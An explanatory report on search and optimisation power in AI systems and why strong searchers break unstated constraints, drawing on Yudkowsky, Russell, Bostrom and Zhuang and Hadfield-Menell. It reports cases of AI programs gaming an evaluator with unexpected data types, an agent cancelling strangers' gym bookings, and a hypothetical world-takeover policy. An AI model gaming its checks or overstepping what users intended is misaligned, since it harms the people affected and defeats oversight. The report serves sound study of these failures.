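# Optimisation power and planning search in AI systems: why capable searchers produce surprising solutions

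## What do search, planning and optimisation power mean?

In artificial intelligence, search means generating candidate solutions to a problem, scoring them, and keeping the best. A chess program that compares possible moves is searching, and so is a language model that drafts a hundred answers while a second program picks the highest-rated one. Search produces much of what AI systems do well, but it also produces failures in which a solution scores very well and breaks an unwritten rule that the system's designers took for granted.

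Computer scientists usually describe a search problem using an objective function, which gives every candidate a number, and a feasible region, the set of candidates the program may consider. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) sets out this textbook version. The "search space" is the set of all candidates the search could in principle reach, which is often much larger than the set its designers have in mind. For example, someone who asks a program for a bridge design pictures bridges, but the program can reach every arrangement of steel that its file format permits.

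### Generate, score, keep

The simplest example is best-of-N sampling. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it as drawing N responses independently from a language model, computing a reward for each, and returning the response with the highest reward. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second model that estimates how much people would like an answer, or from a checker that tests whether mathematics or code is correct. A larger N raises the expected reward but takes more computation. The language model itself doesn't change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the procedure as a Monte Carlo search, meaning a search by random sampling, in which the reward model only reranks finished answers.

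The language model here is the base policy, the behaviour a system starts from before further optimisation. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) points out that as N grows, the selected answers move further from what the base policy would ordinarily produce. Researchers commonly measure that drift with the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another.

In chess, the candidates are sequences of moves. A tree-search program lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, so the possibilities branch like a tree. With thirty legal moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead produces 810,000 lines of play. The program cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth, scores the positions it has reached, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move.

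Evolutionary search builds on a simpler idea, hill-climbing. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains hill-climbing with a puzzle about graphs. The goal is to join as many pairs of 50 points as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. A graph's score is its number of lines, minus a penalty for each forbidden loop. The search starts from a random graph, adds or removes a line, and keeps the change if the score rises. It repeats this until no small change helps.

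Evolutionary methods do this with a whole population of candidates. In AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Georgiev and colleagues used, the candidates are computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which is ordinary code that the user normally supplies, runs each new program and scores it. In the mode the team mostly used, each program is itself a search procedure with a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

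Reinforcement learning fits the pattern more loosely. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The candidates are behaviours and the reward is the score, but the system never stores a winner. Keeping happens gradually, as a shift in what the system tends to do. (Whether a network trained this way also runs a search of its own when it acts is a separate question.)

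In the newest variety, a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs, works on its own. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes the version that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published as "autoresearch". The agent changes some training code, runs an experiment of fixed length, evaluates the result, keeps or discards the change, and repeats the process overnight. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, used such a loop to build software that identifies which Quranic verses a person has recited from a noisy transcript. Their protocol allowed one idea per experiment. The agent ran a scorecard it was not allowed to edit, kept the change if the score improved, and otherwise restored the earlier version. A run ended after thirty experiments or an hour, or sooner if about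 fifteen experiments had brought no improvement. The agent's proposals are far from random, since it can read its earlier results before making the next one, but the test for keeping a change is as mechanical as in hill-climbing.

### What a planner adds

In best-of-n, the reward model rates answers that have already been written, and in the coding loop, the agent's program is scored after it has run. A chess program, by contrast, has to choose a move before any of the moves it is considering have been played. A planner here means a system that searches over sequences of actions by predicting their results before acting. To do this, it needs two further parts.

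A planner has two parts. One is a model of consequences, which takes a situation and an action and predicts the situation that follows. In chess, the rules provide this model exactly. A warehouse robot has to learn much of its model from data and will get some of it wrong. The other part is a value function, which estimates how good a situation is so that the planner doesn't have to search to the end. A crude value function for chess adds up the pieces each side has left. The plan a planner ranks as best is therefore the best according to its predictions and estimates.

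A good planner is also hard to predict in detail. In the essay *Optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on AI risk, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. An opponent can predict that Deep Blue will win far more easily than they can predict its moves. Yudkowsky generalises this into a rough test, which counts a process as optimising when its goals are a better guide to what will happen than its inner workings are.

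### The score and what people want

Suppose a traveller asks a booking program for the cheapest flight from London to Rome on Friday, with one suitcase. The price is the proxy objective, the score that the program optimises. The true objective is what the traveller wants, including what they didn't say. Here, they want to reach their sister's wedding on Saturday morning in a fit state and with the suitcase. "Friday" and "one suitcase" are stated rules, and the program rejects any itinerary that breaks them.

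An unstated constraint is a condition that people expect a solution to meet but that appears in neither the score nor the stated rules. For example, a traveller looking for the cheapest itinerary would rather not cross between two airports at three in the morning, on separate tickets, with forty minutes to spare, but nobody entered that preference into the search program. A human travel agent would apply it without being told. If the cheapest itinerary contains that connection, the program returns it. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way its designers did not intend. Many researchers call the same thing reward hacking. Neither term implies ill intent, since a program that only sorts itineraries by price can produce this result.

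The traveller can add the missing rule after thinking of it, but in practice thinking of it can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the "hidden constraints" that would steer the system towards valid solutions. Some of AlphaEvolve's programs raised their score by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandled.

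One common safeguard is a held-out test, a check that the system never sees while it is optimising. Askarbekuly and colleagues set aside recitations for this purpose in a second round of experiments. A held-out test exposes a solution that works only on the visible cases, but not one that fails under a condition that neither the visible nor the held-out tests cover.

### Measuring the narrowness of a target

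A single measure of how much optimisation a search has done would be useful for comparing, say, chess programs with booking programs. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) contains the best-known proposal, which defines optimisation power by how small a share of the search space scores at least as well as the result found.

1. Rank all possible outcomes by the preferences of the system under study.
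2. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved, including that one, and divide by the total number.
3. Take minus the logarithm of that share to base 2. The answer is in bits.

In symbols, with N outcomes in all and k of them at least as good as the result:

optimisation power = −log₂(k / N)

A system that achieves the second best of eight possible outcomes has an optimisation power of 2 bits, because two of the eight, or one quarter, are at least that good. The best outcome would correspond to 3 bits and the fourth best to 1, since each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. If only one candidate in a million is at least as good as the solution found, the optimisation power is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits.

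The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. For example, well-written books make up too small a fraction of all letter strings of the same length to print conveniently. The logarithm also lets us add the bits for separate achievements. Hitting a target that fills a quarter of one space (2 bits) and another that fills an eighth of an unrelated space (3 bits) means hitting one thirty-second of the combined space, which is 5 bits.

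In best-of-n sampling, the best of a thousand draws has roughly ten bits of optimisation power, measured against the model that produced the draws, and doubling the number of draws adds about one bit. Reaching twenty bits this way takes about a million draws, and forty bits about a trillion. A search that reaches forty bits in an afternoon is using a more efficient method than sampling.

Researchers have not settled on what these terms mean. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, reserves "optimization power" for optimisation per unit of time in its wiki page *Optimization*, by analogy with power in physics. According to its companion page, *Defining optimization*, no formal definition of an optimising system is generally accepted. This report uses "optimisation power" in Yudkowsky's sense.

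### Trouble with the measure

The number of bits depends heavily on how one counts the possible outcomes. A program whose only task is to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can will print 0. If its printer has room for ten digits, there are ten billion possible outputs, and printing 0 scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, the same output scores 66. The measure also gives random choice a score above zero on average. A blind pick among eight equally likely outcomes averages about 1.1 bits, because only the worst of the eight scores zero.

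Yudkowsky's answer to the counting problem is to weight each outcome by how probable it would be without any optimisation. This is sensible, but someone then has to choose that default distribution, which is difficult. One commenter on Matt MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A good default has to reflect that difference, so whoever chooses it must already know how hard each outcome is to bring about, which is close to what we wanted to measure. This objection seems right for open-ended situations. It has much less force for best-of-n, where the base policy is a natural default and anyone can sample from it.

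Optimisation power also ignores the resources a search uses. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* observed that if evaluations, time and other resources do not count, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best. The essay had proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used, but as a measure of intelligence, so optimisation power itself still does not account for them. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gave a different reply, arguing that if the score applies to a complete system, including its hardware and deadline, exhaustive search no longer wins, because a machine that is still searching when time runs out has achieved nothing.

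That reply works for a given machine on a given task, but the measure still doesn't show how sophisticated a method is. Another comment in the same discussion illustrates this with two puzzles. The first is to find the number that gives a required total when added to a known number. The second is to find the settings of true and false that make a long logical formula true. Suppose each puzzle has 300 binary digits to choose and exactly one right answer. Both solutions are then worth 300 bits, even though the first takes one subtraction and no known method solves the second quickly for every formula.

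AI evaluators account for cost more directly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes two common conventions. In the first, evaluators report the score a model reaches at a high level of spending, ideally one beyond which more money no longer improves the score. In the second, they fix a target score and report the least spending needed to reach it, which is finite only if the model can reach that score.

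Armstrong objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how much better it is. A plan that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better gives little cause for alarm. If half of all candidates already achieve 99 per cent of the possible value, one bit of optimisation is enough to reach that level, and the next hundred bits can add at most the remaining 1 per cent.

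### Later proposals

MacDermott's post defines optimisation power as minus log₂ of the probability that an outcome drawn from the default distribution would be at least as good as the one achieved. A score of 2 bits therefore means there was a one-in-four chance of doing this well without the optimiser. For an action with uncertain results, one averages over its possible outcomes.

The obvious next step is to replace the ranking with a utility function, which measures how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky had suggested a version for plans, based on the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's. This accounts for risk, but it still counts plans by rank. Including the size of the utility differences is harder, because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Shifting and stretching its scale, as when converting Celsius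 to Fahrenheit, changes no preferences, so it must not change a sound measure of optimisation power either.

MacDermott tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome and asking what fraction of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the best one supplies two thirds of the total, which gives a score of 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with utility −1,000 and no chance of occurring raises the score for the same achievement to 1.58 bits. That is almost exactly what the plain ranking gives for the best of three, so the utilities now barely affect the score. MacDermott abandons this measure, and the post ends with the search for a better one still open.

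*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a behavioural measure, which is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 in natural-log units, or 1 bit. One that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, or about 0.28 bits, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

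Stretching or shifting the utilities does not change these figures, so the measure avoids the problem that defeated the earlier attempt. However, it still depends on counting in another form. The result varies with which variables the analyst examines and how finely, and any perfectly predictable system looks fully goal-directed towards its own actions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes this criticism and also argues that the definition is too permissive about goals a system cannot reach.

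All of these measures need somebody to supply a ranking, a utility function or a set of candidate goals, and none of them measures whether it is a good one. If the booking program returns the cheapest of a million itineraries, that is 19.9 bits of optimisation when they are ranked by price. But if that itinerary misses the wedding, it may well land in the bottom half when they are ranked by what the traveller wanted, and there it is worth less than one bit.

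## Why would a better search break a rule nobody stated?

A robot delivers parcels from a garden gate to a front door. Its software scores each route by the number of steps, and fewer is better. The door is eight steps straight ahead, but a flower bed one step deep lies in the way. Going round the left end adds one step out and one step back, for a total of 10. Going round the right end takes 12.

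At first the software compares only these two routes, because human couriers already use them, and it picks the 10-step one. Then an engineer lets it search every square on its map. The wider search finds an 8-step route straight across the flowers, and the robot takes it. No one had forbidden this, because human couriers keep off the flowers without being told.

The owner wanted the search to choose 10 steps over 12. It uses the same operation on the same score when it chooses 8 over 10, so it is hard to identify a point where the software began to malfunction.

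### The argument in five premises

The general argument for expecting such results runs as follows.

1. The search space is larger than anyone has reviewed.
2. The score omits some things that people care about.
3. Some candidate that breaks an unstated constraint scores better than every candidate that keeps it.
4. The search is strong enough to reach that candidate.
5. The system selects by score alone.

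Therefore the system returns a candidate that breaks the constraint. The proof is short. Whatever the system returns must score at least as well as the violation it has reached, and no candidate that keeps the rule scores that well. In symbols, if s is the score, V the set of candidates that break the rule and K the set that keep it, premise 3 is

max s(x) over V > max s(x) over K.

Premises 3 to 5 alone are enough for the conclusion. The size of the search space and the gaps in the score explain how a high-scoring violation can exist without anyone knowing about it. The argument doesn't require the system to misunderstand its instructions.

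### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This may be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

Stuart Armstrong's example of a self-driving car helps explain why a search pushes some variables to extreme values rather than arbitrary ones. The car is told to get someone to the airport as fast as possible. Driving slightly faster saves a little time, and because the score doesn't count danger, nothing offsets the gain. The same is true at each higher speed, up to the limit of the engine. The choice of radio station doesn't affect travel time, so the search could pick any station. Russell's "often" allows for variables like that.

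Armstrong calls travel time a stated objective, and calls things like traffic law and passenger survival unstated objectives. Leaving these out does little harm in ordinary conditions, because some unstated objectives are correlated with the stated ones, as being alive and healthy usually is with having a heartbeat, and others hardly vary. A car could learn from thousands of airport trips without meeting one in which the driver killed the passengers. The score therefore appears to work until a search goes well outside the conditions in which the designers checked it.

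Armstrong also thinks Russell's statement is less obvious than it looks. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* describes a widget-making AI with five possible policies. Conventional manufacture yields 10 widgets, efficient manufacture 15, innovative methods 30, dominating the world's widget industry 10,000, and taking over the world 10⁶⁰. An AI that maximises output has a reason to choose the last policy. An AI with a target of 15 can meet it through efficient manufacture and has much less reason to disturb anything else, although Armstrong goes on to argue that even a modest target can reward extreme measures to keep output steady. So Russell's statement is most secure when the optimiser pushes the scored variables to unusual values. An unusual value need not be dramatic; in the garden, it is two steps fewer than any courier had managed.

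In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who set it. In one of his examples, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, attributes designers' failure to foresee such solutions to mental filters. People have innate and learned biases that stop some options from occurring to them, and an AI may lack those biases.

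Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* had made a similar point with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until it gets an outcome that scores well. Its user wants to rescue their mother from a burning building, and enters her distance from the centre of the building as the score. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The request sounds much safer than it is because a human rescuer would never have weighed that plan. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you don't even consider the plans that you assign extreme negative values".

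Some readers object that ordinary rescues are far more common than explosions that throw people clear, so a pump with only a mild preference for distance would usually produce a rescue. That seems right, at least if the pump draws on something like everyday probabilities, so the danger depends on how strongly the pump selects for distance as well as on the wording of the wish.

Bostrom accepts that a very capable AI might know what its programmers meant, but if its final goal is to make people smile, that knowledge would not change the goal. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay to correct readers who thought he was claiming that a superintelligence couldn't predict human values. The essay is about how complex those values are, and so how much a system has to be made to value. Danaher mentions that critics such as Richard Loosemore think the whole worry assumes a style of AI that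 nobody has to build. The critics are right to the extent that knowledge of an unstated rule can prevent a violation if the designers find a way to make it affect the AI's choice.

Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* offers the most general hypothesis, that for most objectives one might write down, the best-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the solution space and looks bizarre to whoever wrote the objective. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard suggested training AIs to make humans smile, using pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that filling space with microscopic smiley faces would score highest, because more faces fit when each is as small as possible.

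A system that maximises the number of smiles will systematically pick tiny ones, because smaller smiles allow for more of them. Ordinary ambiguity would produce odd results only sometimes, as when a system picks at random from everything that counts as a smile. Yudkowsky states two assumptions. One is the orthogonality thesis, which here means that a maximising process doesn't favour what its designers meant unless they build that in. The other is that human values are too complex to be a short formula. The thought experiments establish that the five premises can all be true of one system, but not how often that happens.

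### What would make each premise false

If the search space is small enough, someone can review all of it. A robot that chooses from twelve approved routes cannot surprise its owner much. But combinations multiply quickly. Christof Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, considers a simulated mouse in a maze that has three possible actions and can chain up to ten of them. Wolf-Brenner puts the number of combinations at "well over 500"; the full count is 88,572. A constraint can exclude many candidates without anyone reviewing each one. For example, a fence round the flower bed rules out every route across it, including routes nobody has imagined. But someone has to recognise that the flowers need protecting before they can add the fence.

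The score could also be complete. In chess, a win within the rules is close to everything the owner of a chess program wants from a game. The garden robot's owner could get closer to a complete score by adding a penalty for stepping on the flowers. With a penalty equal to one step, the route across the bed counts as 9 steps, which still beats the 10 steps it takes to go round. The robot goes round only if the penalty is more than two steps. So the score has to give the flowers roughly the weight that people give them.

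Yudkowsky concludes from his burning-building example that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." That may be true of an unlimited search, but it is too strong for most searches people run. A flight-booking program leaves out nearly everything its users value, yet most of the trips it finds are fine, because a search breaks an unstated rule only if doing so improves the score.

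The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3, which is false whenever the best candidate happens to keep the rule. If the flower bed were two steps further to the right, the 8-step route would be both the shortest and harmless, and the wider search would simply have been an improvement. At the other extreme, sometimes no candidate that keeps the rule can succeed. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, security technologist Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan describe an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The only considerate way to do what the user had asked was to wait for a member to drop out. Tasks that are impossible within the unstated rules deserve particular suspicion because any plan that succeeds must break one.

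A search may also be too weak to find the violation. There are 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves in four directions, and only one takes the robot from the gate to the door. A program that tried a hundred of these sequences at random would find it about 0.15 per cent of the time, whereas one that worked outwards from the gate, square by square, would always find it after examining at most 145 squares. Whether a search is too weak therefore depends on its method as much as on the amount of computing, and an upgrade can suddenly remove this protection. Yudkowsky warns that an agent may seem to have only normal solutions available until it can search more widely, which makes its early good behaviour weak evidence about what it will do later.

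Finally, the choice may depend on more than the score. The garden's owner could look at the proposed route on a map and reject it. This works well for a flower bed, because the owner can see the problem at a glance. It works less well for a ten-thousand-line program with a flaw that would take a reviewer a week to find. Adding a person to the process usefully makes premise 5 false only if that person can recognise a violation.

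### Reaching a violation and choosing it

People often run premises 3 and 4 together, as if searching more candidates were itself what makes violations likely. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 breaks some unstated rule, and that a system draws n candidates independently. The chance of meeting at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

That comes to about 1 per cent for 100 draws, 63 per cent for 10,000 and over 99.99 per cent for 100,000. A large search is almost certain to come across a violation.

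But the system returns a violation only if it scores best. If breaking the rule doesn't affect the score, every candidate is equally likely to come top, so the winner is a violation one time in 10,000, whether the search draws a hundred candidates or a hundred thousand. If every violation outscores every rule-keeping candidate, the system returns a violation whenever it draws one, and the chance of that rises from 1 per cent with a hundred draws to near certainty with a hundred thousand.

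Real tasks can fall anywhere between these cases, or outside them. If violations score badly, a larger search makes them less likely to win, because it finds more good candidates that beat them. The risk is harder to notice when violations score worse on average but vary more. For example, most attempts to cheat a test might fail while a few get a perfect score. A small search would then nearly always return an honest solution, but a large one could nearly always return a cheat. Someone who tested only the small search, or looked only at average scores, would have no warning of this.

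### Two kinds of surprise

A solution can surprise people by being a better method than they could have predicted, or by breaking a rule they expected it to keep. People use search largely to find surprises of the first kind. Wolf-Brenner points out that the designers of a search cannot have intended the particular solution it finds, since they were searching because they didn't have one. If "unintended" meant only "unanticipated", a brilliant, legal move in Go would count as a perverse instantiation.

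Yudkowsky calls uncertainty about a more capable system Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. For example, Deep Blue's wins were easier to predict than its moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess computer called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using those probabilities.

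The observer then makes the same forecast for each machine's next move, but very different forecasts of how the game will end. If a machine plays a move to which the observer gave a 1 per cent chance, the observer should conclude that Deep Blue has found something strong that they missed, but that RandomBlue has probably blundered. This difference disappears in a simple, closed game such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and no machine can improve on it.

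Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a system could be less competent than a human overall and still produce strategies that nobody foresaw, because it explores a part of the search space that humans handle badly.

When a strong optimiser does something unexpected, an observer has reason to believe that the action scores well, but not always that it is good. In chess the two are nearly the same. In the garden, an unexpected route is probably short, but the observer can't infer from this whether it damages the flowers.

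Suppose the couriers have also always kept off a strip of gravel beside the path, purely from habit. Their delivery records contain no crossings of either the gravel or the flower bed. A search that counts only steps cannot distinguish a useful shortcut over the gravel from a harmful one over the flowers. Banning everything that couriers have never done would protect the flowers but also rule out the gravel route. The system needs a way to separate human habits from human requirements, whether through a penalty in the score, a forbidden area on the map or a learned model of what people mind.

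People fill in unstated context for one another all the time. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, give the example of asking a friend to get you coffee. The friend might pour a cup from the pot or go to a café, but won't hand you a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an AI agent's actions drift from what a person meant, and their later essay asserts that AI cannot yet grasp such context.

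Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 language models on 205 simulated tasks, each with requirements that a user would expect but not state. For instance, someone who asks a model to make room by deleting old documents doesn't expect to lose a project they are still working on, or the only copy of a file. The models could discover these requirements by looking around before acting. The best model met all of them in 48.3 per cent of the tasks. The figure is a poor guide to how often models fail on everyday requests, because the study kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The results do show that these models already encode some of the difference between habits and requirements, but that in early 2026 they still applied it unreliably in hard cases.

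## When does an incomplete objective make optimisation harmful?

Whether an incomplete objective causes harm depends partly on whether the things it omits compete with the things it scores, and on how much people lose when an omitted thing runs low. A flight-booking program scores little besides price and still finds good trips. The garden robot's score leaves out only one flower bed, but the robot walks across it.

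### Why the best plan is often at a corner

A school has 30 lesson hours a week to divide between maths, reading and music. A timetabling program maximises predicted exam points, with three for each hour of maths and two for each hour of reading. Music has no exam. The program gives all 30 hours to maths, for a predicted 90 points.

Mathematicians call this a linear program, because the score is a weighted sum and the limits on the hours are straight lines. The possible timetables form a triangle whose corners are all maths, all reading and all music. At least one of the best timetables always lies at a corner. In any mixed timetable, swapping an hour of reading for an hour of maths raises the score by one point, and each later swap raises it by another, so the program keeps swapping until the reading runs out. If the two subjects earned equal points, the program could still carry on to a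 corner without lowering the score.

Adding a rule changes which extreme schedule the program picks. If the law requires five hours of reading, the program schedules exactly five, gives the other 25 hours to maths and leaves out music.

Music disappears because it takes up hours that maths could use. The colour of the classroom walls uses no lesson hours, so the objective leaves it undetermined, like the radio station in Armstrong's car. Optimisation can even benefit things the score omits. If children who have eaten breakfast do better in exams, a program that could also order breakfast could raise its score by doing so. Russell's remark about unconstrained variables going to extreme values therefore applies to variables that compete with the scored ones. Such competition is common because many things people value require the same money, time and land.

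Music would still get no hours under a more realistic score. Suppose exam points grow with the square root of the hours, so that early lessons teach more than later ones, and the weights stay at three and two. The best timetable is then no longer a corner, as it has about 21 hours of maths and nine of reading.

### A shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a general version of this problem. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. They give a robot a proxy objective that counts only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. A state of the world, s, is possible only if

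C(s) ≤ 0,

where C is a constraint function that rises with every attribute. In other words, more of anything uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go. The results don't depend on which algorithm it uses.

One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Ad revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to, so the designers count only ad revenue and engagement quality.

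According to the paper's Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state.

1. Suppose that some omitted attribute is still above its floor in the final state.
2. Lower it slightly, which frees some of the shared resource.
3. Spend that resource on an attribute that the proxy counts.
4. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so the robot had not finished.

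The theorem covers any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it counts, so a better formula for exam points doesn't save the music lessons. Step 2 depends on the shared constraint. If the omitted attribute were the children's breakfast, cutting it would lower the exam results, so the robot would have no reason to cut it. The model's assumption that less of any attribute always makes room for more of another excludes such cases.

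Theorem 1 doesn't show that anyone ends up worse off, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may even be optimal. If a charity's funding kept music from falling below five hours a week, a program that pushed music down to that floor would do little damage.

### Four goods and 100 units

To see when optimisation does damage, suppose someone has 100 units of a resource to divide between four goods, A, B, C and D. Their utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts. They start with 4 units in A and 32 in each of the others, so their utility is 2 + 3√32, or about 18.97. The proxy counts only A, so the robot keeps moving units into A. Suppose it takes them equally from the other three.

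| Units in A | Units in each other good | Utility with square roots | Utility with natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 18.97 | 11.78 |
| 25 | 25 | 20.00 | 12.88 |
| 56 | 14.7 | 18.97 | 12.08 |
| 81 | 6.3 | 16.55 | 9.93 |
| 99 | 0.33 | 11.68 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | no lower limit |

With square roots, utility rises at first because the owner started with too little of A. It reaches its maximum of 20 when each good has 25 units. A robot that stopped there would have done exactly what its owner wanted, even though its objective included only one of the four goods. By the time A has 56 units, utility is back to its starting level, and at 100 units it is down to 10. The proxy rises throughout, so someone who watched only the proxy would not notice utility falling.

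The content recommendation example has the same structure but different units. Its utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the result of optimising each pair of attributes the designers might count, and in every case total utility eventually falls below its starting level.

Counting more goods in the proxy reduces the damage. If the proxy is the sum of the square roots of two goods, the robot puts 50 units in each and utility ends at 14.14. With three goods, utility ends at 17.32, still below the 18.97 the person started with.

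The harm also depends on the starting point. Someone who began with one unit of each good and 96 unused units would have a utility of 4, and the same crude robot would raise it to 10. An incomplete objective therefore does the most harm when people already have a good supply of the things it leaves out.

### Worse than the best, or worse than before?

When A has 50 units, utility is 19.32, which is 0.68 below the best possible result but 0.35 above the starting point. Under a theory based only on distance from the best result, this would count as a loss, although the owner has gained.

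Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this objection to much of the theoretical literature in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They propose measuring harm from a "baseline value", the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline without causing a catastrophe, so they add a second reference point, "orthogonal value". This is the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want, such as a world whose state is drawn at random at every moment.

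Orthogonal value is typically far below the baseline, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. A result is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards orthogonal value, or roughly the more of that human work the agent undoes. The concern with an incomplete objective is damage as a by-product, so this seems a better scale than one running down to the worst possible outcome, which only a capable and malicious agent would aim for.

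### When the loss has no floor

The last column of the table uses natural logarithms instead of square roots. Up to 56 units in A, the two columns follow a similar course. After that, utility with logarithms falls much faster, and it falls without limit as the other goods run out. At 99.99 units in A, it is about −12.5.

With the square-root formula, enough of one good can make up for having none of another, but with the logarithmic formula no amount can, just as King Midas's gold could not make up for his lack of food. Including three of the four goods in the proxy then no longer helps much, because the omitted good falls towards zero and total utility falls without limit.

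Theorem 2 in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* states when this happens in general. It has two conditions.

The first is compactness. For any level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. For every incomplete proxy in the model and any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to that level or below.

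The proof builds on the previous one. It starts with the set of possible states whose utility is at least u, where u is low enough to leave the robot room to lower an omitted attribute. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute, spend the freed resource on a counted one and get a higher proxy score. The states with the highest proxy scores overall must therefore have utility below u.

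Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the compactness condition is necessary for the guarantee as well as sufficient. If compactness fails at some level of utility, one can construct an incomplete proxy that a robot could maximise while utility kept returning to at least that level.

Diminishing returns usually lead to compactness. In the paper, the "sensitivity" of an attribute is the extra utility from spending a little more of the resource on it. Compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows. This also requires that utility and resource use are both sums over the separate attributes, and that the resource needed to increase any attribute by one more unit never approaches zero. Economists assume diminishing returns for most goods, so the first condition of Theorem 2 is fairly plausible.

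The second condition is more doubtful, and it makes a large difference. If something outside the robot's control keeps at least 10 units in each of B, C and D, the robot has to stop at 70 units in A. Utility with logarithms is then 11.16, only a little below the initial 11.78. The paper describes its recommender example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but the loss there is also limited, because lowering an attribute below zero makes its square larger and uses up resources instead of freeing them.

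The theorem also describes the eventual outcome without estimating when it will occur. In the four-goods example, the robot can multiply A sixfold before utility starts to fall. The guarantee of harm no longer applies if the owner halts the robot in time, revises its objective while it works, or prevents it from changing the omitted attributes.

### Counting everything at the wrong rate

Many everyday proxies leave out part of what people value. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth also criticises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for considering only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy might count every attribute and still be simpler than what people want.

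The four goods show how badly such a proxy can do. Suppose the robot maximises

1.01 × A + B + C + D.

This proxy counts everything, with almost equal weights. But it is a weighted sum with a fixed budget, so the best solution puts the whole budget into the item with the largest weight. Putting all 100 units in A scores 101, and any other division scores less. Utility with square roots is then 10, the same as when the proxy ignored B, C and D.

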